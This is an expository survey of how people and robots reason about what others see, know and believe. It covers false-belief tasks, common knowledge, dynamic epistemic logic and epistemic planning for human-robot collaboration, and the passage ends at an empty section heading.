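# Perspective-taking in multi-agent systems: how robots and people reason about what each other knows

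## What it means to take another agent's perspective

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out what another agent can see, knows or believes, as distinct from one's own view and knowledge. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program that books meeting rooms. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in one environment, where what one does affects what the others should do. Psychologists have studied perspective-taking in children and apes for decades. Roboticists and computer scientists began studying it later, because machines that work among people or other machines often encounter agents whose information differs from their own.

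A nurse on a hospital ward leaves a supply cart in room 4 and goes on her break. While she is away, a delivery robot moves the cart to room 7 so that the cleaners can get in. When she comes back for the cart, she goes to room 4. A robot that uses only its own map, which shows the cart in room 7, cannot predict this and has no reason to tell her that the cart has moved. To predict where she will look, it needs to account for what she saw before she left and what she missed.

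### Seeing, knowing and believing

The simplest kind of perspective-taking is visual, which means working out what another person sees from where she stands. The developmental psychologist John Flavell divided it into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether she can see an object at all. For example, the sofa may hide the cat from me but not from her in the doorway. Level 2 is working out how the scene looks from her side. If she is facing me, the dog on my left is on her right. For a robot that has a map of the room and an estimate of where a person is looking, both levels are mostly geometry. For level 1, the robot traces a line from her eyes to the object and checks whether anything blocks it. For level 2, it recomputes the positions of the objects from her standpoint.

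An agent can know about things it no longer sees, so working out what it knows takes more than geometry. A nurse who stocked the linen cupboard this morning knows that it holds towels, even with the door shut. A visitor looking at the same shut door does not know this, although both have the same line of sight. They differ in what each has seen and heard, and when.

An agent can believe that the cart is in room 4 when it is in room 7, but it cannot know this, because only true statements can be known. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, writes $K_a\varphi$ for "agent *a* knows that φ", where φ is any statement. Formally, *a* knows φ when φ is true in every possible world consistent with *a*'s information. One of the logic's standard principles, $K_a\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, "states that what is known is true" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). Removing that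 principle and keeping the rest gives a logic of belief.

People act differently when they lack information than when they hold a false belief. A nurse who doesn't know where the cart is will ask or search, but a nurse who wrongly believes it is in room 4 will go straight there without asking. Ignorance also seems easier to recognise in others than false belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a set of tasks on which preschoolers in North America and Europe understand that a person can lack a piece of information before they understand that a person can be wrong about it. Human infants understand even earlier, at around a year old, that people can differ in what they see. Apes and monkeys also understand that others can be ignorant, but it is doubtful whether they understand false beliefs.

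When roboticists say a robot has a belief, they usually mean a stored estimate that the robot acts on, such as the cart's position on its map. Using the word this way implies nothing about inner experience.

Theory of mind is the broader ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Perspective-taking supplies part of what such a prediction needs. Knowing that the nurse believes the cart is in room 4 is not enough to predict where she will walk; one also needs to know that she wants the cart.

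### The false-belief task

Correctly predicting what other people will do is weak evidence of having thought about their beliefs. Bloom and German (2000), drawing on a point the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1978, describe a person who knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches someone else look for food. She may expect the other person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Predicting from where the chocolate is and predicting from what the other person believes give different answers only when that person is mistaken.

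Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed a test of perspective-taking in 1983. A child watches a story in which a character puts an object (a boy's chocolate, in the best-known version) in location *x* and leaves. While he is gone, someone moves it to location *y*. When he returns, the experimenter asks the child where he will look. The child knows that the object is in *y*, so to answer *x* she has to distinguish the character's belief from her own knowledge and answer from that belief.

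PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, includes the study's abstract, which gives results for children who saw two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to *x* both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong failed to remember the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories, with the character wanting either to help a friend find the object or to mislead a rival. A boy who wrongly thinks the chocolate is in *x* will send his friend to *x* and lie to his rival by sending him to *y*, where the chocolate actually is. Children who had passed the first question worked this out 85% of the time.

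The younger children's errors are systematic. As Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) point out in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, most three-year-olds name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing between the two places. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some hold that young children do not yet distinguish beliefs from reality, others that they do but cannot hold back what they themselves know. A robot that predicts everyone's movements from a single map makes the same mistake simply because it has nowhere to store a second version of the world.

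Children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically before school age, but it is less clear what a right answer proves. A child could pass by using a rule of thumb such as "people who were away look in the wrong place", without representing what the absent person thinks. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss sceptics who suspect something like this and who point to puzzling results from control stories in which the character's belief is true, though they themselves favour the standard reading. The worry is serious for any machine that takes the same test, because a shortcut is often easier to build or learn than the ability the test was designed to detect.

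### Beliefs about beliefs

People can have beliefs about other people's beliefs. The order of a belief is the number of levels of belief it contains. "She thinks it is in the box" is first order, and "he thinks she thinks it is in the box" is second order. A fact about the world that involves nobody's beliefs is zero order.

Arslan and colleagues use a story that separates the facts, one person's belief about them, and another person's belief about that belief. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. Then, while both children are out of the room, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. So the chocolate is in the TV stand, Murat will look in the toy box, and Ayla thinks Murat will look in the drawer.

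Children learn to answer the question about Ayla one to three years after they can answer first-order questions. When Arslan and colleagues asked 72 five- and six-year-olds this question, only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were "the toy box", which is where Murat will in fact look, and 29% were "the TV stand". Many of these children therefore took Murat's perspective but didn't work out what Ayla believed about it.

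An agent has to estimate another agent's perspective from its own, so a robot can easily repeat Ayla's mistake. She reasons that Murat was out of the room and therefore missed the move. The method is good, but it fails because she has not seen everything that Murat saw. Likewise, if the nurse glanced through the door of room 7 without the delivery robot noticing, the robot will wrongly conclude that she has a false belief.

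### Common knowledge

*Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) retells the original second-order story in short form. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then go their separate ways. Somebody tells each of them that the truck has moved to the church, but neither learns that the other has heard. John therefore thinks Mary will go to the park to buy ice cream, and he will look for her there if he wants to find her, although both of them know that the truck is at the church.

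Philosophers call a fact that every member of a group knows mutual knowledge. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. For John and Mary, write $E\varphi$ ("everyone knows φ") for $K_J\varphi \wedge K_M\varphi$. Common knowledge is then the endless conjunction

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \dots$$

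Both of them know the truck's new position, so $E\varphi$ is true, but they don't both know that they both know it, so $EE\varphi$ is false. If someone had told them together, each in the other's hearing, every formula in the series would be true.

A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), simplified here to two diners, shows that knowing what another agent knows can change how one acts. Cathy and Mark have both eaten ribs and have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped their face. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Both already knew what the cook announced, because each could see the other's messy face. But Cathy thought her own face might be clean, in which case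 Mark would not have known that anyone was messy. After the announcement, she can be sure that he knows. If her face were clean, he would therefore realize that his was messy and wipe it at the first ring. When he doesn't, she concludes that her own face is messy. Mark reasons the same way about Cathy.

Working through an infinite series seems too much for any real agent, and Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps of nesting already make people uncomfortable. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that nobody needs to work through the series if it follows from a public event. Everyone knows that the event happened, everyone who knows this also knows that the others know it, and everyone can draw the same conclusion from it. An announcement to a whole room is such an event. Co-presence, which means being in the same place when something happens, often works too, because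 both agents witness the event and know that the other did.

### Why agents in one building know different things

Buildings tend to prevent co-presence. Walls and closed doors block lines of sight, and people leave. Blackburn and colleagues describe a principle of inertia, by which a belief persists until the agent acquires a contrary one. So the nurse on her break still believes that the cart is in room 4, though she can no longer see it. This is sensible, because otherwise she would have to search the ward again for everything she had put down. But when something changes without her seeing it, her belief about it becomes outdated and nothing alerts her.

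Agents also differ in what their sensors detect. A robot with a laser scanner at ankle height detects table legs and misses what lies on the table, while a person in the same room sees the tabletop and ignores the legs. Robots on one network can narrow the gap between them by pooling their data, but the nurse is not on the network. An agent may also fail to notice something it is in a position to see. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a pedestrian holds up traffic by crossing against a red light that every motorist has noticed but she has not. A robot car that assumed she had noticed the light would have wrongly predicted that she would stay on the kerb.

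### From chimpanzees to robots

The research began when Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on a problem in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it. They took her choices as a sign that she understood the man's purpose. Understanding a purpose is different from understanding a belief, and Wimmer and Perner's task with children gave psychologists a way to test for the latter. In 2002 the roboticist Brian Scassellati applied the idea to machines. His paper *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* described how Alan Leslie's and Simon Baron-Cohen's psychological accounts of child development might guide the building of a robot that attributes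 beliefs and goals to people. The work he described as already under way was on more basic skills: finding faces and eyes, and telling living things from lifeless ones by the way they move. The field has since spread to driving software and many other areas, but in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) complains that researchers still build partial models without first defining what they are modelling.

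Some researchers give an agent an explicit logical model of who knows what, including what each party knows about the others, and have it plan with that model. Others keep only a record of what each agent has seen or heard, and work out its beliefs from that record. Others have the agent infer beliefs from behaviour, by calculating probabilities or by training a neural network on examples. Some doubt that the agent needs any model of other minds, and have it coordinate through shared conventions and direct responses to what others do. Researchers disagree about how many orders of belief are worth tracking, whether an agent that answers questions about beliefs correctly also works well with a partner, whether people benefit from a robot that tracks their beliefs, and when such a robot should speak up.

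## Planning with an explicit model of what each agent knows

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A classical planner describes a situation as a list of facts, such as the cart being in room 7, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Epistemic planning extends this to what agents know or believe, so "the nurse knows where the cart is" can be a goal, a condition for acting or the effect of an action. Thomas Bolander and Lasse Dissing in Denmark, and Thorsten Engesser, Bernhard Nebel and Robert Mattmüller in Germany, use dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) for this. DEL represents knowledge by sets of possible worlds and describes how actions change it. They claim that a robot with such a model can coordinate with people without first agreeing on a plan with them.

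### What separate knowledge bases leave out

A simpler design gives the robot a separate store of facts for each agent. The robot keeps its own map and a second map for the nurse, and updates hers only when she would have seen the change. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe this as the typical approach among earlier planners for robots that work with people, and argue that it fails when the robot must reason about what one agent thinks another knows.

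In the opening example, a woman asks a robot to help find her glasses, and the robot plans to find them and then tell her where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that cannot take her perspective may detect the glasses and tell her that they are in her hands. It should have worked out that she could not have picked them up without knowing where they were, so the goal had already been reached.

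A second map would be enough to avoid that blunder, but not to handle a case where the glasses are in one of two closed boxes and the robot peeks into box 1 while she watches. She still doesn't know where the glasses are, but she now knows that the robot knows, so it makes sense for her to wait for an answer instead of searching. She can't record this in a store of facts for the robot, because she would have to enter either "box 1" or "box 2" and she doesn't know which is right. With possible worlds, she can represent it as two worlds she considers possible, in each of which the robot knows where the glasses are.

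Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, concede that a programmer could nest stores to some fixed depth, but the earlier robots and virtual characters they surveyed all used only one level.

### Possible worlds and perspective shifts

Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) explain the method with an example about two friends in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*. Bob wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is on holiday, and she is happy to lend it. She has put the key under the door mat, but Bob doesn't know that. Let $m$ stand for "the key is under the mat".

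Two worlds are enough to describe this. In world $w$, the real one, the key is under the mat. In world $v$ it is not. Anne can tell the two apart. Bob can't, so a link labelled "Bob" joins them. In general, an epistemic state is

$$s = (W, (\sim_i)_{i \in A}, L, W_d)$$

Here $W$ is a finite set of worlds, $A$ is the set of agents, and $L$ lists the facts that are true in each world. The link $w \sim_i v$ means that agent $i$ cannot tell $w$ from $v$. The designated worlds $W_d$ are the candidates for the real world from the standpoint of whoever is modelling the situation. An all-seeing narrator has one candidate, while an agent who is making a plan may have several. The earlier definition of knowledge, as truth in every world consistent with the agent's information, can now be written with links:

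$$w \models K_i\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w \sim_i v$$

A statement is true in the whole state when it is true at every designated world. In the apartment example, Anne knows $m$, Bob does not, and Anne knows that he does not. These three facts follow from two worlds and one link, so nobody has to enter them separately. Statements at any order of belief follow in the same way. Common knowledge, defined earlier by an endless conjunction, can also be checked in finitely many steps, because φ is common knowledge if it is true at every world reachable from the real one by following links, whichever agents they belong to.

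A perspective shift turns the state into the same state as agent $i$ sees it. The worlds and links stay as they are, and the designated worlds become all those that $i$ cannot rule out:

$$s^i = (W, (\sim_j)_{j \in A}, L, \{v : w \sim_i v \text{ for some } w \in W_d\})$$

Anne's perspective has one designated world, $w$, and Bob's has two, $w$ and $v$. A statement is true in $s^i$ exactly when $i$ knows it in $s$. Anne can also shift to Bob's perspective from her own, which gives $(s^{Anne})^{Bob}$, Bob's view of the situation as she understands it. Anne should consult this view before relying on Bob to do anything.

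### How an action changes the state

DEL describes an action by an event model, which is structured much like a state but has possible events in place of worlds. Each event $e$ has a precondition $pre(e)$, which must hold for it to happen, and a postcondition $post(e)$, which lists what it changes. Links connect events that an agent cannot tell apart, and the designated events $E_d$ are those that may actually occur.

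Engesser and colleagues call Bob's attempt to get the key *try-take*. The proposition $h$ means "Bob has the key". In event $e$, the key is there and he takes it, so the precondition is $m$ and the postcondition is $h \wedge \neg m$. In event $f$, the key is not there, so the precondition is $\neg m$ and nothing changes. Anne is away and cannot see which event happens, so a link labelled "Anne" joins them.

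The product update $s \otimes a$ computes the state that results from action $a$. It pairs each world with each event that can happen in it:

$$W' = \{(w,e) : w \models pre(e)\}$$

$$(w,e) \sim'_i (w',e') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w \sim_i w' \text{ and } e \sim_i e'$$

$$W'_d = \{(w,e) \in W' : w \in W_d \text{ and } e \in E_d\}$$

A fact is true in $(w,e)$ if $post(e)$ makes it true, or if it was already true in $w$ and $post(e)$ does not make it false. Under the rule for links, an agent confuses two outcomes only if it could confuse the worlds they came from and could also confuse the events that produced them.

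After *try-take*, the two remaining pairs are $(w,e)$, where Bob has the key, and $(v,f)$, where he doesn't. No link joins them, because both agents can tell them apart. Bob could not tell $w$ from $v$, but he can tell $e$ from $f$ by whether he finds the key. Anne cannot tell $e$ from $f$, but she already knew where the key was. Since $w$ was the real world, the real outcome is $(w,e)$, where it is common knowledge that Bob has the key.

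### Why Anne has to phone

By this calculation, the one-step plan "Bob takes the key" reaches the goal, including from Anne's perspective, since her designated world is also $w$. A standard planner working for Anne would therefore accept the plan and stop searching.

But Bob is the one who has to act, and from his perspective both $w$ and $v$ are designated worlds. After the update, his possible outcomes are $(w,e)$ and $(v,f)$, and in $(v,f)$ he has no key. He will know which outcome he is in once he has lifted the mat, but beforehand he can't count on success. Anne can work this out by shifting to his perspective, so she has no reason to expect him to lift the mat.

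Engesser and colleagues build that reasoning into the definition of a plan. Write $((a))\varphi$ for "action $a$ is possible, and φ will hold afterwards", and let $i_1$ be the agent who carries out the first step, $i_2$ the agent who carries out the second, and so on. A series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that starts from the state $s_0$ is an implicitly coordinated plan for the goal γ when

$$s_0 \models K_{i_1}((a_1))\,K_{i_2}((a_2)) \cdots K_{i_n}((a_n))\,\gamma$$

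Without the $K$ operators, this is the standard definition of a plan. With them, whoever takes the first step must know that it is possible and that it leads to a situation where whoever acts next knows the same about the next step, and so on until the goal is reached. The formula does not hold for *try-take* alone, because Bob does not know that it will give him the key.

A phone call repairs the plan. Telling Bob where the key is counts as an action like any other, with a single event whose precondition is $m$ and which changes no physical fact. World $v$ does not satisfy the precondition, so the update removes it and Bob has one world left. From there he knows that *try-take* will work:

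$$s \models K_{Anne}((announce))\,K_{Bob}((try\text{-}take))\,h$$

Anne doesn't have to tell Bob to lift the mat, or agree with him that he will. Once he knows where the key is, he can work out the rest of the plan himself. He could not have worked out the whole plan in advance, because for all he knew there was no key for Anne to tell him about.

A robot can also make up for what a person doesn't know by acting, instead of telling them the missing fact. Bolander's (2021) slides, *Epistemic Planning*, give a similar problem in which a robot knows which of two boxes holds a cube and the person who wants it does not. A plan in which she picks it up herself fails from her point of view, but the robot can fetch the cube and hand it to her.

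The definition considers only plans that are certain to succeed. A real Bob might well look under the mat without being told, because it takes little effort and people often leave keys there, but the model doesn't represent guesses that are worth trying.

### Plans with branches

An agent often learns something halfway through a plan. In another example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can pass it only to agent 2, and only the person holding the envelope can read the name on it. The plan "agent 1 passes it to 2, who passes it to 3" is implicitly coordinated for agent 1 but not for agent 2, who doesn't yet know whose letter it is. Agent 2 can instead prepare a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. Under this policy, agent 2 keeps the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and otherwise passes it on. An implicitly coordinated policy has to work in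 every situation that the acting agent considers possible, including those that an outside observer could rule out. It is therefore harder to find than a central planner's policy, and in some problems only the central planner has a solution.

The method can also handle agents who want to keep a secret. Engesser and colleagues tried their planner on a puzzle in which Alice and Bob hold three cards each from a pack numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Bob must tell each other their hands by public announcements without letting Eve learn who holds any single card. There are 140 possible deals, so the initial state has 140 worlds. To keep the search manageable, the researchers required Alice to name five possible hands, one of them her own, and Bob then to name Eve's card. That still left 46,376 possible announcements for Alice. After about two hours, the planner chose one for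 the case where she holds 0, 1 and 2, which was "my hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245". Suppose Eve holds 3. Bob, with 4, 5 and 6, can rule out every hand but 012. Eve can rule out only 034 and 236. No card is in all three of the remaining hands, and each card she cannot see is in at least one of them, so she cannot tell who holds any of those cards.

Planning was much faster for letter passing. Finding a plan among 50 agents took five seconds on average, and finding a policy for 30 agents who could check only whether a letter was for them took 39 seconds. Reasoning about knowledge took little computation because the number of worlds never exceeded the number of possible addressees. Planning time still grew exponentially with plan length.

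### How the 2021 planner searches

Bolander and colleagues rebuilt the planner in 2021 and put it on a robot. It searches a graph that alternates between choices and outcomes, a method called AND-OR search. At a choice, one good action is enough, so the node is solved if any of its branches is (OR). After an action, the planner must be ready for every possible outcome, so all the branches have to be solved (AND). The search repeats these steps:

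1. Take the next unexplored situation and go through every action in the library, whoever would carry it out.
2. Shift to the perspective of the agent who would carry out the action. If the action isn't possible from there, skip it.
3. Compute the product update from that perspective, and merge worlds that make no difference to what anybody knows.
4. If the resulting state is new, split it into one situation for each designated world. Put those that don't yet satisfy the goal in the queue.
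5. Mark a situation as solved if it reaches the goal, or as dead if nothing can lead from it to the goal, and pass the result back up the graph.

Once the planner has solved the starting point, it extracts a policy for each agent, choosing the one with the shortest worst case. The robot carries out only its own policy and uses the rest to predict what the person could sensibly do.

The goal has to be common knowledge that the glasses have been found, so that whoever finds them still has a reason to say so. If the woman found her glasses and the robot did not realise it, the robot would keep searching.

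The merging step matters because an agent must do the same thing in situations it cannot tell apart. Two states are equivalent when exactly the same statements are true in them, including all statements about who knows what. To merge worlds within a state, the planner first groups them by the facts true in them and the agents who have links there. It then splits any group whose members differ in which groups they link to, and repeats this until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes a single world. The planner follows a fixed order, so equivalent states become identical, including the numbering of their worlds. It can therefore look up whether it has met a state before, whereas the 2017 planner had to compare states.

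### What the benchmarks measured

Bolander and colleagues compared the two planners on a path-finding task in which agents move through a grid without knowing each other's destinations. The instances had two to four agents and 4 to 22 positions, and each run had a 48-hour limit. The 2017 planner was faster on small instances but ran out of time on the three largest. Bolander and colleagues report a 19-fold speed-up on the largest problem, presumably the largest that both planners finished.

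In the path-finding task, two states are equivalent only if they are identical, so merging added work and did not contribute to this gain. With merging switched off, the new planner was about 43 times as fast as the old one on an instance with four agents and 16 positions. Part of the improvement came from the quicker look-up.

The researchers used a coin-flip test to show how much merging can help. Two agents take turns flipping a coin, and only the one who flips it sees the result. Without merging, the number of worlds doubles with every flip because each world records the whole history. After 20 flips there are about a million worlds, though only the last flip still matters. With merging, the state stays at two worlds, heads and tails. Planning time then grows roughly in line with the number of flips, whereas it grew exponentially for both the baseline without merging and the 2017 planner.

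The coin-flip test is the best possible case for merging and the path-finding task is the worst, so the benefit in an ordinary building would depend on how much of the past becomes irrelevant. The path-finding instances are also far smaller than a hospital ward.

### The planner on a robot

The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid about the height of a child, helped by two cameras that tracked faces, body poses and marked objects. In each cycle, it first updated its epistemic state with every action the cameras had detected, including its own. For each action, it used the product update to predict the possible outcomes and discarded those that did not match what the cameras saw. It then acted if the policy gave it something to do in the new state, and waited if the policy left the next step to someone else. If someone had done something the policy did not cover, the robot made a new plan from there.

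In one scenario, the robot and a person each had to find their own cube among four closed boxes, two within the robot's reach and two within the person's. The planner had the robot look into its two boxes and announce the location of the person's cube if it was there. The robot said nothing about any other cube it found. The plan included the announcement because the goal required the person to know where her cube was, and the other cubes were not part of the goal. The robot had no programmed rule about being helpful or brief. Bolander and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rates.

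### A robot that passes false-belief tasks

A year earlier, Dissing and Bolander had used DEL on a Pepper robot to track people's beliefs, including false ones, but the robot did not use them to plan. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. They could move the cubes, leave and return. The robot watched and could answer questions such as "Where does A believe the red cube is?"

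The robot used one-way links to allow for false beliefs. A link for agent A from world $w$ to world $v$ means that if $w$ is the real world, A thinks $v$ may be. When someone acts, the update makes two copies of every world, one unchanged and one in which the action has taken effect. The real world is now one of the changed worlds. Agents who saw the action have links among the changed worlds. Agents who missed it have links from the changed worlds back to the unchanged ones, so their beliefs stay the same.

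Suppose A puts the red cube into box 1 and leaves, and B moves it to box 2. In the real world the cube is now in box 2, and B's link leads from that world back to itself. A's link leads to a world with the cube in box 1, where both A and B believe it is in box 1. Asked where A thinks the cube is, the robot checks the worlds A's links lead to and answers "box 1". It can also report that A believes that B believes the cube is in box 1. This is the false-belief task that Wimmer and Perner designed for children, with the robot in the child's role.

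Dissing and Bolander tested the robot 25 times with 50 people who had not met it before, in different places and lighting. The robot got the false beliefs right every time, but in most runs it missed at least one action and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat it. The most common cause was a cube that moved too fast, which blurred the marker the cameras used to recognise it. The researchers argue that the robot will pass any false-belief task that uses only actions it supports, provided it perceives them correctly. The trials support the claim about reasoning, but the robot's perception often failed, and people going about their work will not repeat a movement because a camera missed it.

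They also invented a second-order task. The cube starts in box 1, and A leaves. B moves it to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly without task-specific programming.

This task leaves out secret observation, which makes many second-order stories hard. The robot assumed that everyone it could see was watching everyone else, and that they all knew this, so it could not represent someone like Murat, who secretly watched his sister move his chocolate. Dissing and Bolander made this assumption to keep the system simple, but the logic does not require it.

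The robot could also use its model to decide when to speak. If a person said she had come for a certain cube, the robot told her where it was only if she did not already have the right belief. If she reached for a box, the robot checked whether she wrongly believed that an object was in it, and if so told her where the object had gone.

### Where the two robots fall short

The 2021 robot planned, unlike the 2020 robot, but only the 2020 robot could represent a false belief. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) explains the technical difference. In a logic of knowledge, every world has a link to itself for every agent, so nobody ever rules out the real world. A logic of belief requires only that each agent has a link from every world to some world, so its beliefs are consistent but may be false. The 2021 planner could represent that the nurse knows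 her cart has moved to room 7 or that she is unsure, but not that she is confident it is still in room 4, so it could not predict that she would walk straight to room 4.

One-way links are still not enough for a robot that corrects people. Suppose the only world the nurse considers possible has the cart in room 4, and the robot tells her it is in room 7. The standard update removes every world in which the announcement is false, which leaves her with none. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, so she would then believe every statement, including that the cart is in room 4 and that it isn't. Dissing and Bolander note that standard DEL cannot model recovery from a false belief. Their 2020 robot could therefore tell a person that she was wrong, but it had no sound way to record that she now knew the truth. The model also assumed that the robot itself was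 never mistaken.

Bolander and colleagues also list turn-taking as a limit. The model allows only one action at a time, so everyone else had to stand still while one party acted. The robot showed a green light when people could move. Taking turns this way works at a table with boxes but not in a corridor. The planner also cannot produce policies that repeat a step until it works, and it stores every possible world separately. On some problems it may never finish. No algorithm can decide for every epistemic planning problem whether a plan exists.

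Engesser and colleagues had also pointed out that because each agent plans for itself, two agents may choose plans that don't fit together. The agents then have to replan, and in some cases they can keep undoing each other's steps forever.

### Planners that allow for mistakes

Researchers had built planners for belief well before 2021. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) uses a logic of belief and can revise beliefs that turn out to be wrong. For teams of people and robots, *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses plausibility models, which Dissing and Bolander had named as the likely remedy. Such a model ranks the possible worlds by how plausible each agent finds them, and an agent believes what is true in the most plausible ones. For the nurse, the world with the cart in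 room 4 would rank first, and the world with it in room 7 would rank lower. When the robot tells her that the cart is in room 7, she rules out the room 4 world, and the room 7 world becomes the most plausible. However, the designer has to decide in advance what each agent would believe on learning something unexpected. In *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Shekhar, Favier and Alami take a practical approach, with a robot that plans for people who leave the room for a while.

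Researchers are still working out how agents should revise their beliefs about each other. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) starts from the observation that real sensors and actions are uncertain, so agents can hold only beliefs and must revise some of them when an action shows them to be false.

Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that planning requires. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) builds on the 2021 merging method but keeps only the distinctions that matter up to a chosen order of belief, so more worlds merge. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) examines programs that describe a set of worlds with a formula instead of listing them. A building with 20 doors, each open or shut, has over a million possible worlds, but a formula that leaves every door undecided is very short. Checking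 whether a statement holds after a series of actions is equally hard in the worst case with formulas and with lists. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) trains a graph neural network, which takes diagrams of nodes and links as input, to guide the search towards promising states. Bolander (2023) had listed such guidance among the field's open questions in *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*.

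Planners have been hard to compare because they cover different parts of DEL and use different input formats. Burigana and Fabiano's language provides a common format for all of DEL, including problems with false beliefs. It is the basis of the International Epistemic Planning Competition (2026), the first contest of its kind. The organisers run each planner on problems its developers have not seen. Scoring gives priority to the number of correct solutions, then to the range of problems a planner can handle, and then to speed.

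### Acting at the same time

The turn-taking limit has received less attention. The programme of the 2026 *Workshop on Planning and Reasoning about Beliefs, Goals and Intentions (PR-BGI)* at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, includes a paper by Ludovico Deponte on DEL models of concurrent actions. Bolander, the invited speaker, described a different gap in implicit coordination. If you lift one end of a heavy box, I can infer that you expect me to lift the other. Game theorists call this kind of inference, from a past choice to the chooser's expectations, forward induction. Under the 2017 definition, I must know enough to do my part, but I don't have to consider why you started lifting. Bolander wants to add forward induction to DEL so that a robot can recognise people's goals from what they do.

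In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), robots that cannot communicate explore an area for tasks that they have to do together. When a robot finds one, it simulates where its teammates could be to predict what they are likely to be doing, then chooses an action such as starting the task or looking for help. The method draws on dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), but the robot's epistemic state is only a list with one entry for each teammate, set to 1 if the robot believes that the teammate has found the task and to 0 if not.

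## Tracking only what each agent has seen or been told

With a log of events, the robot can predict where the nurse will look for her cart without listing the worlds she considers possible. The log records that she left the cart in room 4 at 9:00 and went on her break, and that the robot moved it to room 7 at 9:20 with nobody else around. The robot searches the log for the last time she saw the cart, finds room 4, and expects her to go there.

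Several research groups build planners on this idea, with good reason to think it covers most useful perspective-taking. People get their beliefs about a building mostly from what they see and hear, and they keep those beliefs until something contradicts them. A programmer can usually specify who can see what, but specifying how each action changes everyone's beliefs about everyone else is laborious and easy to get wrong. A record of what a nurse has seen also stays small, because a door she hasn't checked adds nothing to it, while doubling the number of worlds she considers possible.

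Such a record also avoids the objection that Bolander and colleagues raised against separate stores of facts. The woman who watches the robot peek into a closed box can record that it looked, even though she cannot record what it now knows.

### Computing what another agent sees

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2022), in *Planning with Perspectives*, describe a planner that stores one situation $s$, as a list of variables and their values. One variable might be the cart's room, and another whether door 7 is shut. For each agent $i$, the programmer writes a perspective function $O_i$, which takes a situation and returns the part of it that the agent can see. The function has to meet three conditions:

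$$O_i(s) \subseteq s$$

$$O_i(O_i(s)) = O_i(s)$$

$$\text{if } s \subseteq s' \text{ then } O_i(s) \subseteq O_i(s')$$

An agent's view of a situation must meet three conditions. The agent sees only true values, taking the agent's view of its own view changes nothing, and filling in more of the situation never makes the agent see less.

Knowledge then comes down to sight. Write $S_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ sees whether φ is true". An agent knows φ when φ is true and the agent sees whether it is:

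$$K_i\varphi \leftrightarrow \varphi \wedge S_i\varphi$$

For nested knowledge, the planner applies one agent's function to the output of another's. $O_b(O_a(s))$ is the part of agent $b$'s view that agent $a$ can see. If the shut door remains in the description after both functions are applied, $a$ knows that $b$ knows it is shut. A third order of knowledge requires a third function call.

The function can be any program, so it can include geometric calculations. In one of the paper's examples, two cameras face each other with an object between them. The function uses each camera's position, direction and angle of view to work out what that camera can see. Both cameras see the object and each other, so the object's presence there is common knowledge. Another object stands behind the first camera, where only the second can see it. Its position is common knowledge but its value is not. The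 first camera can work out that the second knows the value, but doesn't know the value itself. "Seeing" can also represent hearing a message on the telephone or having access to a post on a social network.

While searching for a plan, the planner applies only the physical effects of each action. It calls the perspective functions only when a goal or an action's precondition mentions what somebody knows.

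### Remembering what is out of sight

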